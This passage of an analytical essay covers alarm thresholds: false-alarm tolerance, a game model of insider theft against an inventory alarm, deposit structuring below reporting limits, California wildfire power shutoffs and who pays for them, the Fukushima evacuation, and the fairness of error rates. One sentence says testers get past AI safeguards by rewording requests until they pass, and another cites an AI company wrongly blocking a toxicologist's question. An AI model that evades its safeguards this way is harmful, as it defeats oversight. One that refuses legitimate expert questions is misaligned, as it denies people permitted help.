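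The same thing happens in the running example if the response is a warning. Suppose the share of people who obey equals the share of warnings that are correct. At the score threshold of 2.32, that share is 27%. Raising the threshold to about 2.8 increases it to 46%, and the net benefit grows by more than a quarter even though the system detects far fewer dangers.

Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, close to the 58% in the model. Roulston and Smith suggest imperfect obedience as a possible justification, since severe weather usually has a low cost-loss ratio. But their more general version, in which high probabilities are rare and people's tolerance of false warnings can vary, provides little support for this. For rare events, a threshold of 60% is best only if people are very intolerant of false warnings. Such people respond only to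 near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur, so raising the threshold to suit them reduces costs by less than 5%. The largest reduction, over 50%, occurs when precautions cost 1% of the loss, confident forecasts are common and people are only slightly intolerant. The best threshold is then about 30%.

The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly people lose patience with false alarms, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. Research on American tornado warnings suggests that people are somewhat less likely to protect themselves in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false. But those areas may differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

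Hurricanes may be different, because people who have evacuated once unnecessarily often seem willing to evacuate again. Perhaps this is because a hurricane takes days to arrive, so they can follow the forecasts and judge for themselves, whereas a tornado warning gives them minutes. They may also not see a near miss as a false alarm.

The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real for some warnings, but it is probably much weaker than in the simple model, where only one person in ten would be willing to act even if 45% of warnings were false. If so, a forecaster with a low cost-loss ratio should set the threshold somewhat above that ratio but well below 58%.

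Roulston and Smith, like Keith and Mason, prefer that forecasters publish probabilities, which also means they don't have to guess how patient people are. Publishing probabilities helps less with a siren, which can only be on or off. Roulston and Smith also point out that people copy their neighbours and remember recent errors best, so the right threshold for a siren may change over time.

Automatic triggers work without anyone obeying them, but only if people leave them switched on. A driver who disables automatic braking after a few needless stops loses its protection in every later emergency. For that driver, e has fallen to zero, and a higher threshold would have been safer even though it missed a few more dangers.

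### A thief who knows the alarm level

Traders and villagers react to the threshold because it affects them, but a thief studies it to defeat it. *A Simplified Game Theory Model for the Optimum Alarm Level* (Dresher, Messinger and Moglewer, 1980) considers a plant that handles nuclear material and regularly compares its stock with its records. Measurement and recording errors keep the two from ever matching exactly, so a small shortage may not be a real loss. The plant has to decide how large a shortage should raise the alarm.

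The usual method was to set the alarm at a conventional level, such as two standard deviations of the normal error. Dresher and colleagues treat the problem as a game. An insider chooses whether to take nothing or a fixed amount K. The plant measures only the resulting shortage, which includes random measurement error, and raises the alarm if it exceeds the threshold. False alarms and undetected thefts each cause the plant a loss, and the insider tries to maximize the plant's expected loss.

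If the threshold is low, the insider does best by taking nothing and letting the plant pay for false alarms. If it is high, the insider does best by stealing. The plant's best threshold is the one at which the two options do it equal harm:

cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate = cost of a missed theft × miss rate.

This is the same equation as the minimax rule for a disputed base rate. With K at two standard deviations and the running example's costs of 10 and 70, it again gives a threshold of 0.37 and an expected cost of about 3.6. An adversary makes the worst case a serious possibility by trying to bring it about, so this much caution is more reasonable here than when the base rate was merely unknown. It seemed excessive then because nobody had reason to think that danger was so common.

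At this threshold the insider is indifferent between stealing and not stealing, but the plant will keep the threshold only if the insider steals with a particular probability, about one third in the example. The plant would do better with a lower threshold if theft were more likely, and with a higher one if it were less likely. The base rate of theft therefore results from the game, and no one could have measured it beforehand.

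Dresher and colleagues calculate an example in which an undetected theft costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold is 1.281 standard deviations, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and an expected cost of a tenth of one false alarm. Their equation implies that the amount stolen is about five standard deviations. The conventional threshold of two would produce fewer false alarms, but an insider who knew the plant used it would steal every time, and the expected cost would be more than 13 times as high.

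Like the price ratio, the equation can also be used backwards, to find how bad a threshold implies a false alarm is compared with a missed theft. If the theft to guard against is four standard deviations, a threshold of two is best only when the two errors are exactly as bad as each other. A plant that used the conventional level was acting as though they were, which few people would say about nuclear material.

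A real thief can also choose how much to take. Suppose the thief wants to remove as much as possible on average without detection, and doesn't mind being caught. If the threshold is two standard deviations, the best amount to take is about 1.7 standard deviations, which escapes detection 63% of the time. If the plant raises the threshold to three, the best amount rises to about 2.35. Raising the threshold therefore raises the scores of dangerous cases, and someone who studied past thefts would find most of them just below the old alarm level.

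A thief who takes a little before each inventory may never set off the alarm. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a thief who takes half a standard deviation before each of 12 inventories removes six standard deviations in total and has a 44% chance of escaping detection. The plant can respond by adding up the shortages, as CUSUM does. If the measurement errors are independent, testing the total of all 12 catches this thief 85% of the time instead of 56%, with the same overall chance of a false alarm.

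### Random and secret thresholds

Dresher and colleagues prove that the plant's best strategy in the game is a single fixed threshold, rather than one that changes at random to keep the thief guessing. Only the insider gains from acting at random. When the insider steals with the equilibrium probability, one threshold has the lowest expected cost, so using any other threshold part of the time can only raise the average. The plant doesn't need to keep its threshold secret either. The threshold makes both of the insider's options equally harmful, so the insider gains nothing from learning it.

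The measurement error has the same effect as a random threshold, because even a thief who knows the threshold can't be sure of staying below it. But people who control their scores exactly can stay just below a fixed threshold. American banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, for example, so people with something to hide deposit slightly less. Suppose that a bank instead drew a new threshold at random for each deposit, anywhere between $5,000 and $15,000. People avoiding reports would then do best to deposit $7,500 at a time. Three in four of those deposits would go unreported, so an average of $5,625 per deposit would escape, little more than half of what the fixed threshold lets through. If honest deposits are spread evenly over the same range, the bank would report no more of them than before.

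When nobody is trying to evade the trigger, randomizing the threshold only does harm. In the running example, using a threshold of 2 half the time and 3 the other half gives an avoidable cost of 0.59 per case, compared with 0.54 for a fixed threshold of 2.32. Randomizing also treats identical cases differently, which is hard to justify to the person who got the lower threshold.

A secret threshold that never changes is a weaker defence than a random one, because an adversary who can try repeatedly will find it. People who test AI safeguards, for example, reword a request until it gets through. Secrecy works better when each attempt is risky or expensive, as with stealing nuclear material. In financial markets, secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to get ahead of a threshold they don't know. Clapham's study found no magnet effect with either published or unpublished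 thresholds, so it gives no evidence that markets need secrecy.

Secrecy can even be harmful if the aim is to deter. Dresher and colleagues assume that the insider wants only to cost the plant as much as possible, but most thieves also want to stay out of prison. Suppose that a thief would gain as much from an undetected theft of two standard deviations as he would lose by being caught. He will steal only if he is more likely than not to escape, which requires a threshold above two. A plant that sets its threshold just below two and announces it will have no thefts of this size and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If each false alarm costs 10, the plant's expected cost falls from 3.6 to about 0.23.

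Every alarm in that plant's records would be false. With a base rate of zero, the cost formula implies that the alarm should never sound, but an engineer who set it that way would bring the thefts back.

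## Who pays for false alarms

In the theft game, the plant bears the consequences of both false alarms and losses, so it has good reason to balance them. Many people who set thresholds bear the consequences of only one kind of error. A carmaker does not pay for every bumper that an unneeded stop damages, and an AI company loses little when it wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question. Even with perfect information about dangers and harms, people in this position might choose a threshold that benefits them but harms everyone else.

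### Private and social thresholds

Let B be the net benefit of responding to a real danger, which is eL − C1 in the cost formula. Suppose that whoever sets the threshold receives a share a of B and pays a share b of the false-alarm cost C0. Responding is worthwhile for that person when q × aB exceeds (1 − q) × bC0, so the preferred threshold is

bC0 / (bC0 + aB).

If a and b are equal, they cancel, and the designer prefers the threshold that is best for society, even if both shares are only a hundredth. When the shares differ, the designer's preferred threshold is no longer the best one for society. The table uses the running example, where B is 70 and C0 is 10.

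| Share of B received | Share of C0 paid | Preferred probability threshold | False-alarm rate | Dangers caught | Avoidable cost per case, for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 12.5% | 1% | 37% | 0.54 |
| All | Half | 6.7% | 2.4% | 51% | 0.58 |
| All | A tenth | 1.4% | 12% | 80% | 1.33 |
| A tenth | All | 59% | 0.03% | 7% | 0.65 |

A designer who bears only a tenth of the harm from false alarms lowers the threshold from 0.125 to 0.014. Society's total harm is then 1.33, almost twice the 0.70 it would suffer with no trigger. The designer bears only 0.26 of the 1.33 and so has no reason to object. Society does nearly as well when the designer bears half of the false-alarm harm as when the designer bears all of it, and the trigger is worse than having none only when the designer's share falls below about 30%.

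The last row describes an operator with the opposite incentive, such as a chemical company that loses production in a shutdown while its neighbours would bear most of the harm from a leak. Even this row is optimistic, because it assumes that the company also bears only a tenth of the shutdown cost when the leak is real. If the company instead bore all 10 units of every shutdown and a tenth of the 80 units of harm averted, it would lose 10 units by shutting down and avoid only 8, so it would never shut down voluntarily, even if it were certain of a leak.

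### How California's utilities decide to cut the power

High winds can blow branches into power lines, and the sparks can set fire to dry vegetation. *Beneath the smoke* reports that between 2016 and 2020, power lines caused six of California's 20 most destructive wildfires. Utilities can prevent such fires by turning off the lines before the wind arrives, but this leaves everyone on those lines without electricity. The California Public Utilities Commission's history of the practice, *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*, dates the utilities' authority to do this from a 2012 ruling.

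Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, describes its rules for shutting off power in its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026). PG&E first checks that the weather is dry and windy enough. The conditions include sustained winds above 19 mph and relative humidity below 30%. It then applies three tests, any one of which can justify a shutoff, much like one-of-three voting among sensors. The first multiplies the probability that a line will start a fire by the probability that the fire will become catastrophic. The second checks for simulated fires with flames over 10 feet long that spread faster than 0.375 mph, so it can justify a shutoff where a fire would be extreme even if the line is unlikely to fail. The third takes account of trees and equipment that inspectors have marked as needing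 work.

The utility Southern California Edison (2026) uses a fire index from 1 to 17 together with wind speed. The index threshold is 13 in most areas but 11 on Catalina Island, where people have few ways to escape. The usual wind threshold for lines with bare wires is 31 mph, or 46 mph in gusts. For fully insulated lines, it is 40 mph, or 58 mph in gusts. The company lowers these figures when firefighters are scarce or during large events that involve many circuits.

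A person makes the final decision to shut off power, with the help of a ratio that the regulator requires in some form. Southern California Edison divides a score for the harm of a wildfire by a score for the harm of the outage, and treats a ratio above 1 as support for a shutoff. To score the outage, it assumes 24 hours without power and a loss of $250 per customer, and it estimates deaths and injuries from past blackouts. PG&E calculates a similar ratio, but its meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below 1, because the fire simulations cover only the first eight hours.

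A ratio of wildfire harm to outage harm that is just above 1 may not justify a shutoff. Southern California Edison's description of its wildfire score lists the people, buildings and land that a simulated fire would threaten, but not the probability that the power line would start one. If the score omits that probability, the ratio compares the harm from an outage with the harm from a fire that is sure to happen. A fire 1,000 times as harmful as an outage would then give a ratio of 1,000, but if the line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting it, the shutoff would on average do ten times as much harm as it prevented.

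The assumed outage length of 24 hours may also be too short. Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, found that the median Californian shutoff from 2013 to 2019 lasted 86 hours, about 3.6 times as long. If harm rises in proportion to time, a circuit with a ratio of 2 for a 24-hour outage would have a ratio of about 0.6 for an 86-hour one.

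### Who pays for fires and who pays for outages

Under California law, a utility whose equipment starts a fire generally has to pay for the property that burns, even if it was not negligent. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of claims from several fires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Later that year, the state created a fund that reduces utilities' liability, and in 2026 the largest utilities were pressing the legislature to reduce that liability further.

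Customers mostly bear the cost of outages. After PG&E's long shutoffs in the autumn of 2019, Anthony Gantner brought a class action for $2.5 billion. He claimed that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its lines, not that they were unnecessary given the state of the grid. According to Justia, the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the law protecting the regulator's authority barred such a suit. Bloomberg Law's *Top California Court Curbs PG&E-Induced Blackout Liability* (2023) reports the court's concern that these claims could introduce improper considerations into shutoff decisions.

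That concern is reasonable, since a utility that feared a lawsuit after every outage might leave the power on in dangerous winds. But a utility that pays for fires and not for outages already has a financial reason to err towards shutting off the power, much like the designer in the third row of the table. The ruling also removes a reason to maintain the lines, because the company does not pay for the outages that better maintenance would prevent. The regulator also opposed blanket immunity. In its brief to the court, the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) accused PG&E of overreaching by claiming protection for any conduct that the commission had authorised.

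The commission's penalties are small compared with the estimated losses to customers. In November 2024 it approved penalties of about $2.3 million for Southern California Edison and $1.8 million for PG&E over their 2021 shutoffs. At Southern California Edison's figure of $250 per customer, losses for the 515,589 customers who lost power in its two shutoffs of January 2025 come to about $129 million. The company says the figure is only for comparing risks, and reserves the right to dispute it in court.

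Utilities bear some other burdens from shutoffs, but they still pay far less for outages than for fires. They have to warn customers, open centres where people can charge devices, and report every shutoff to the regulator. Outages also anger voters and politicians. After one of the 2019 shutoffs, PG&E credited households $100 and businesses $250.

### The harm that shutoffs do

Wilner and colleagues compared emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions on days with power shutoffs with those on the same weekdays in the same month and postal area. When more than 593 customers in an area lost power, the odds of a visit for breathing problems rose by 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The odds of a visit for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of lung diseases that block the airways, rose by 29% (15% to 44%). These increases were larger when there was also wildfire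 smoke. They found no increase in visits for heart disease or psychiatric problems, or during smaller shutoffs.

Some people with COPD depend on an oxygen concentrator, a machine whose battery often lasts only three to four hours. Nearly all the shutoffs lasted more than eight hours, so even the shorter ones outlasted these batteries. If failing batteries cause the harm, this could explain why longer shutoffs were no worse than shorter ones.

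People made 8,237 visits for breathing problems on shutoff days over the seven years. If the 6% increase applied to all of them, shutoffs caused roughly 470 extra visits, with a plausible range of 160 to 820. This estimate leaves out children, people who put off seeking care, and deaths outside hospital. The increase was probably greater than 6% for people who lost power, because the study also counted neighbours who didn't.

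These harms look small compared with a fire like the one in 2018, but the comparison depends on how many fires the shutoffs prevented, which nobody knows. Inspections after a shutoff give some evidence. On 15 July 2026 PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers, 151 of them in a programme for people who need electricity for medical reasons. Gusts reached 55 mph, but patrols found no damaged lines and no branches caught in them. Southern California Edison also found no damage or branches after cutting power to 65 customers later that month. Both shutoffs were probably false alarms, although a branch can touch a wire and blow away without leaving a trace. A false alarm does not show that the decision was wrong, since the companies had to decide before they knew what the wind would do.

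### Lower thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Southern California Edison's shutoff events fell from 12 in 2020 to 8 in 2023, then rose to 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. One event in January 2025 lasted 15 days. The company changed how it applies its fire index that year. Southern California Edison (2025) estimated that, in weather like 2024's, the new criteria would increase the number of days it prepared for shutoffs by 20–40% and make events up to twice as large.

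In October 2025, the president of the California Public Utilities Commission criticised the size and length of Southern California Edison's power shutoffs, the new criteria and the company's warnings to customers. She wrote that shutoffs should be a last resort, used only when the benefits outweigh the other risks to public safety (California Public Utilities Commission, *SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program*, 2025). Southern California Edison (2025) acknowledged in reply that it had not always met expectations. The Center for Accessible Technology, which represents people with disabilities, had already complained in July. According to a proposed decision by the commission, the centre argued that the company's performance had worsened and that the commission's own reviews were inadequate.

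Misses were as prominent as false alarms in this period. The Eaton fire of January 2025 was one of the deadliest in California's history, and a 2026 investigation report confirmed that a Southern California Edison transmission line had started it. But that line was already out of service, so lower thresholds for the lines that serve customers would not obviously have prevented the fire.

Southern California Edison's main answer to the regulator is to make its lines safer, which allows higher thresholds. Its action plan (Southern California Edison, 2026) reviews 22 circuits that had repeated shutoffs in 2025, not counting shutoffs in January. On 15 of the 17 circuits that still need work, the company expects winds to exceed the new thresholds for 50–90% less time. Some of this work will continue until the end of 2028, and the company generally raises a threshold only after protecting an entire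 section that it can switch off separately. Dividing circuits into smaller sections helps sooner. On one circuit, a new switch and weather station cut the number of customers likely to lose power from 1,645 to 65.

Shutoffs have continued, and CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026) reported on one in October. Warnings can be false alarms too. Before Southern California Edison cut off 65 customers in July 2026, it warned 5,631 that they might lose power, or about 87 customers warned for each one cut off.

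### The Fukushima evacuation

When a government sets the threshold for an evacuation, the resulting harm also falls mainly on other people. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. In April it extended the evacuation to places further away where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation in a year. That threshold was the lowest in the range of 20 to 100 millisieverts that international guidance recommended for emergencies. At the peak, about 165,000 people from Fukushima Prefecture were living away from home, including many who had left without an order.

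Local panels have attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and the stress of displacement. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no documented harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. The tsunami also drove people from their homes, so the evacuation can't be blamed for all 2,300 deaths. In Miyagi and Iwate, which the tsunami hit harder, panels recorded about one indirect death for every ten direct ones. At that ratio, Fukushima would have had about 160 indirect deaths. This suggests that the nuclear accident and the response to it account for most of the rest, although the panels may have applied different standards.

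Much of the early harm came from moving frail people hastily. More than 50 patients died during or soon after evacuation from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant, some after hours on buses without medical care. Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed 328 residents of five nursing homes and found that their death rate was 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before the disaster. The figure varied greatly between homes, and one showed no clear increase, so careful preparation may have reduced the risk.

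Murakami and colleagues (2015) estimated the days of life lost by evacuating three nursing homes rapidly and by waiting. Residents lost about 11,000 days in total from the rapid evacuation. If they had stayed until an orderly move in June, residents and staff together would have lost 27 days to radiation, or 5,800 if each person had received a dose of 100 millisieverts. The figure of 27 leaves out any deaths from the later move, but the gap is so wide that sheltering looks clearly better for these residents even if that move had caused quite a few deaths.

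The case is less clear for everyone else. Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of relocation with the life expectancy it saved, and concluded that the doses did not justify relocating anyone for the long term. But they had dose figures that the officials who gave the orders lacked. In March 2011 the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which the government might have had to move people living up to 170 km from the plant. Sheltering was also difficult. Between 20 and 30 km from the plant, where the government told people to stay indoors, drivers refused to deliver and food, fuel and medicine ran short.

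Sheltering could have prevented many deaths in the first weeks, while earlier return could have prevented only some of the deaths among long-term evacuees. Some towns stayed closed for six years or more. Returning sooner would have ended the displacement, but living in places with few doctors and shops has its own risks. The evidence supports sheltering patients whom nobody could move safely and reviewing the evacuation order once officials knew the doses, but it is not enough to reliably estimate how many deaths were avoidable.

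### Harm done and harm allowed

So far every death has counted equally, whether the response caused it or failed to prevent it. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five. James Rachels replied in 1975 with two cases. One man drowns a child for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches a child drown when he could easily have prevented it. If the second man is no better than the first, the difference between doing harm and allowing it cannot matter in itself.

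Applying Foot's view means counting each unit of harm from the response k times as much as a unit it fails to prevent, which multiplies both C0 and C1 by k. In the running example, the probability threshold becomes k/8. Double weight raises it from 0.125 to 0.25, and the trigger catches 23% of dangers instead of 37%. The unweighted harm rises only from 0.54 to 0.57, so a moderate preference for not doing harm adds little harm here. If k is 8 or more, the response should never start.

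It is not always obvious whether an institution has done harm or only allowed it. When a power line starts a fire, the utility has done harm, because the spark came from its own equipment. Foot's distinction therefore gives a utility no reason to prefer leaving the power on. It counts more heavily against a government that orders patients out of a hospital to protect them from a danger someone else created.

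The distinction also matters less when the response protects the same people who bear its false alarms, and each of them can expect to gain. It is then hard to say whom the extra weight would protect. Early airbags did not meet these conditions, because they killed children while mostly saving adult drivers.

### Consent and compensation

One could require the consent of everyone who might be harmed by a false alarm. This works for a patient choosing a defibrillator setting, but not for a shared power line, where a single household could refuse and leave a whole valley at risk of fire.

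Compensation is a less demanding condition. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. American courts have applied a similar idea to emergencies. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, saving the ship but damaging the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. On this view, even a justified shutoff can create a duty to compensate the people who lost power.

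There is a strong case for compensating people who lose more from a power shutoff rule than they gain, even when nobody has made a mistake. The main objection is that the rule benefits everyone in the long run, because a customer who loses power today may keep their house thanks to a later shutoff. That is a good answer if the burdens even out, but often they do not. Customers on one Southern California Edison circuit went through six shutoffs in 2025, not counting January, while most of the company's customers had none. Someone on that circuit who depends on an oxygen concentrator may lose more from the rule than they gain, even if it makes the area as a whole safer.

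### Equal false-alarm rates

False alarms can also affect some social groups more than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

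Both claims can be true at once. Write P for the share of activations that are correct. Rearranging the earlier formula for that share gives

F = [p / (1 − p)] × H × (1 − P)/P.

If two groups have the same hit rate H and the same P but different base rates p, their false-alarm rates F must differ, except in extreme cases such as a perfect detector. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related one.

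Suppose the running example's trigger covers two groups of equal size, with 1% of cases dangerous in the first and 10% in the second. If it responds whenever the probability of danger exceeds 12.5%, the false-alarm rate is 1% for safe members of the first group and 13% for safe members of the second. Using the same score threshold for both groups would equalise the rates. The best such threshold, about 1.45, gives both groups a rate of 7% but raises the average avoidable harm from 1.52 to 1.82 per case. The trigger then responds at a 21% probability of danger in the second group but at only 2.4% in the first, which is worse for the first group than having no trigger.

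Robert Long (2021) argues that unequal false-alarm rates are not unfair in themselves, because they can arise when a system treats everyone with the same probability of danger alike. Deborah Hellman (2020) defends comparing error rates, because a large difference between two groups is a sign that something may be unfair and needs an explanation. Hellman's position is more useful in practice. The cause may be a real difference in danger, but it may also be a detector that works worse for one group, or records that exaggerate how dangerous that group is. In the last two cases, fixing the detector or the records helps the group without harming anyone else.

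Even if everyone on a line loses power equally often, a household with an oxygen concentrator suffers far more than its neighbours. Equal shutoff rates are therefore a poor goal, especially since utilities have to cut power where the wind is dangerous. A better goal is to reduce harm to the people who suffer most.

### Remedies

Making whoever sets the threshold liable for false alarms raises b directly, but a customer can seldom prove that a line would not have started a fire if it had stayed on. Because the cost formula includes the harm of every response, correct or not, a utility could instead pay each customer a fixed sum for every hour without power. No court would then have to decide which shutoffs were false alarms. The payments need not match the losses exactly, since in the running example a designer who pays half the false-alarm cost already chooses a fairly good threshold.

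The payments would also give the utility a reason to maintain its lines. *Application to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (Lynch, 2022), a brief in the Gantner case, cites Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues for placing costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For shutoffs this is usually the utility, because a household can buy a battery but cannot insulate 50 miles of wire. But shareholders would have to bear the payments. If the utility recovered them through higher bills, customers would share the burden more fairly, but the utility would have no new reason to change its threshold.

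Charging utilities for outages while capping their liability for fires could overcorrect, moving a utility from the third row of the first table to the fourth, where it leaves the power on too long. Anyone reforming one liability should therefore consider the other.

When money cannot repair a harm, it is better to help people beforehand than to compensate them later. The utilities already lend or give batteries to some customers with medical needs, and PG&E used temporary generators to keep power on in Lockwood in July 2026. A wheelchair user who keeps large animals there told the company that leaving would not have been feasible. Such measures lower C0 rather than shift it to someone else, so they would be worthwhile even if nobody owed compensation.

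Appeals suit responses that last long enough to reverse, such as a closed account or a frozen payment. They cannot undo an airbag injury or a day without oxygen. Successful appeals also reveal false alarms, but only among people who know they can appeal and have time to. If a company blocks 1,000 people and 60 of the 100 who appeal win, at least 60 blocks were wrong, but the company can't tell from appeals how many of the other 900 were.

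Publishing error rates costs little and makes the other remedies easier. California's utilities already report how many customers each shutoff affected and what damage the patrols found. A regulator could combine several years of these reports to see how often each company's shutoffs coincide with damaged lines. Companies should publish their misses as well as their false alarms, because a company that published only false alarms could improve its record by shutting off power less often.

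Letting people choose their own thresholds avoids shifting harm onto others when the chooser bears the consequences of both false alarms and missed events. This works for earthquake alerts, where some users tolerate far more false alerts than others. It would fail for power-line shutoffs, because a household that kept its electricity on in a gale would put the whole town at risk of fire.
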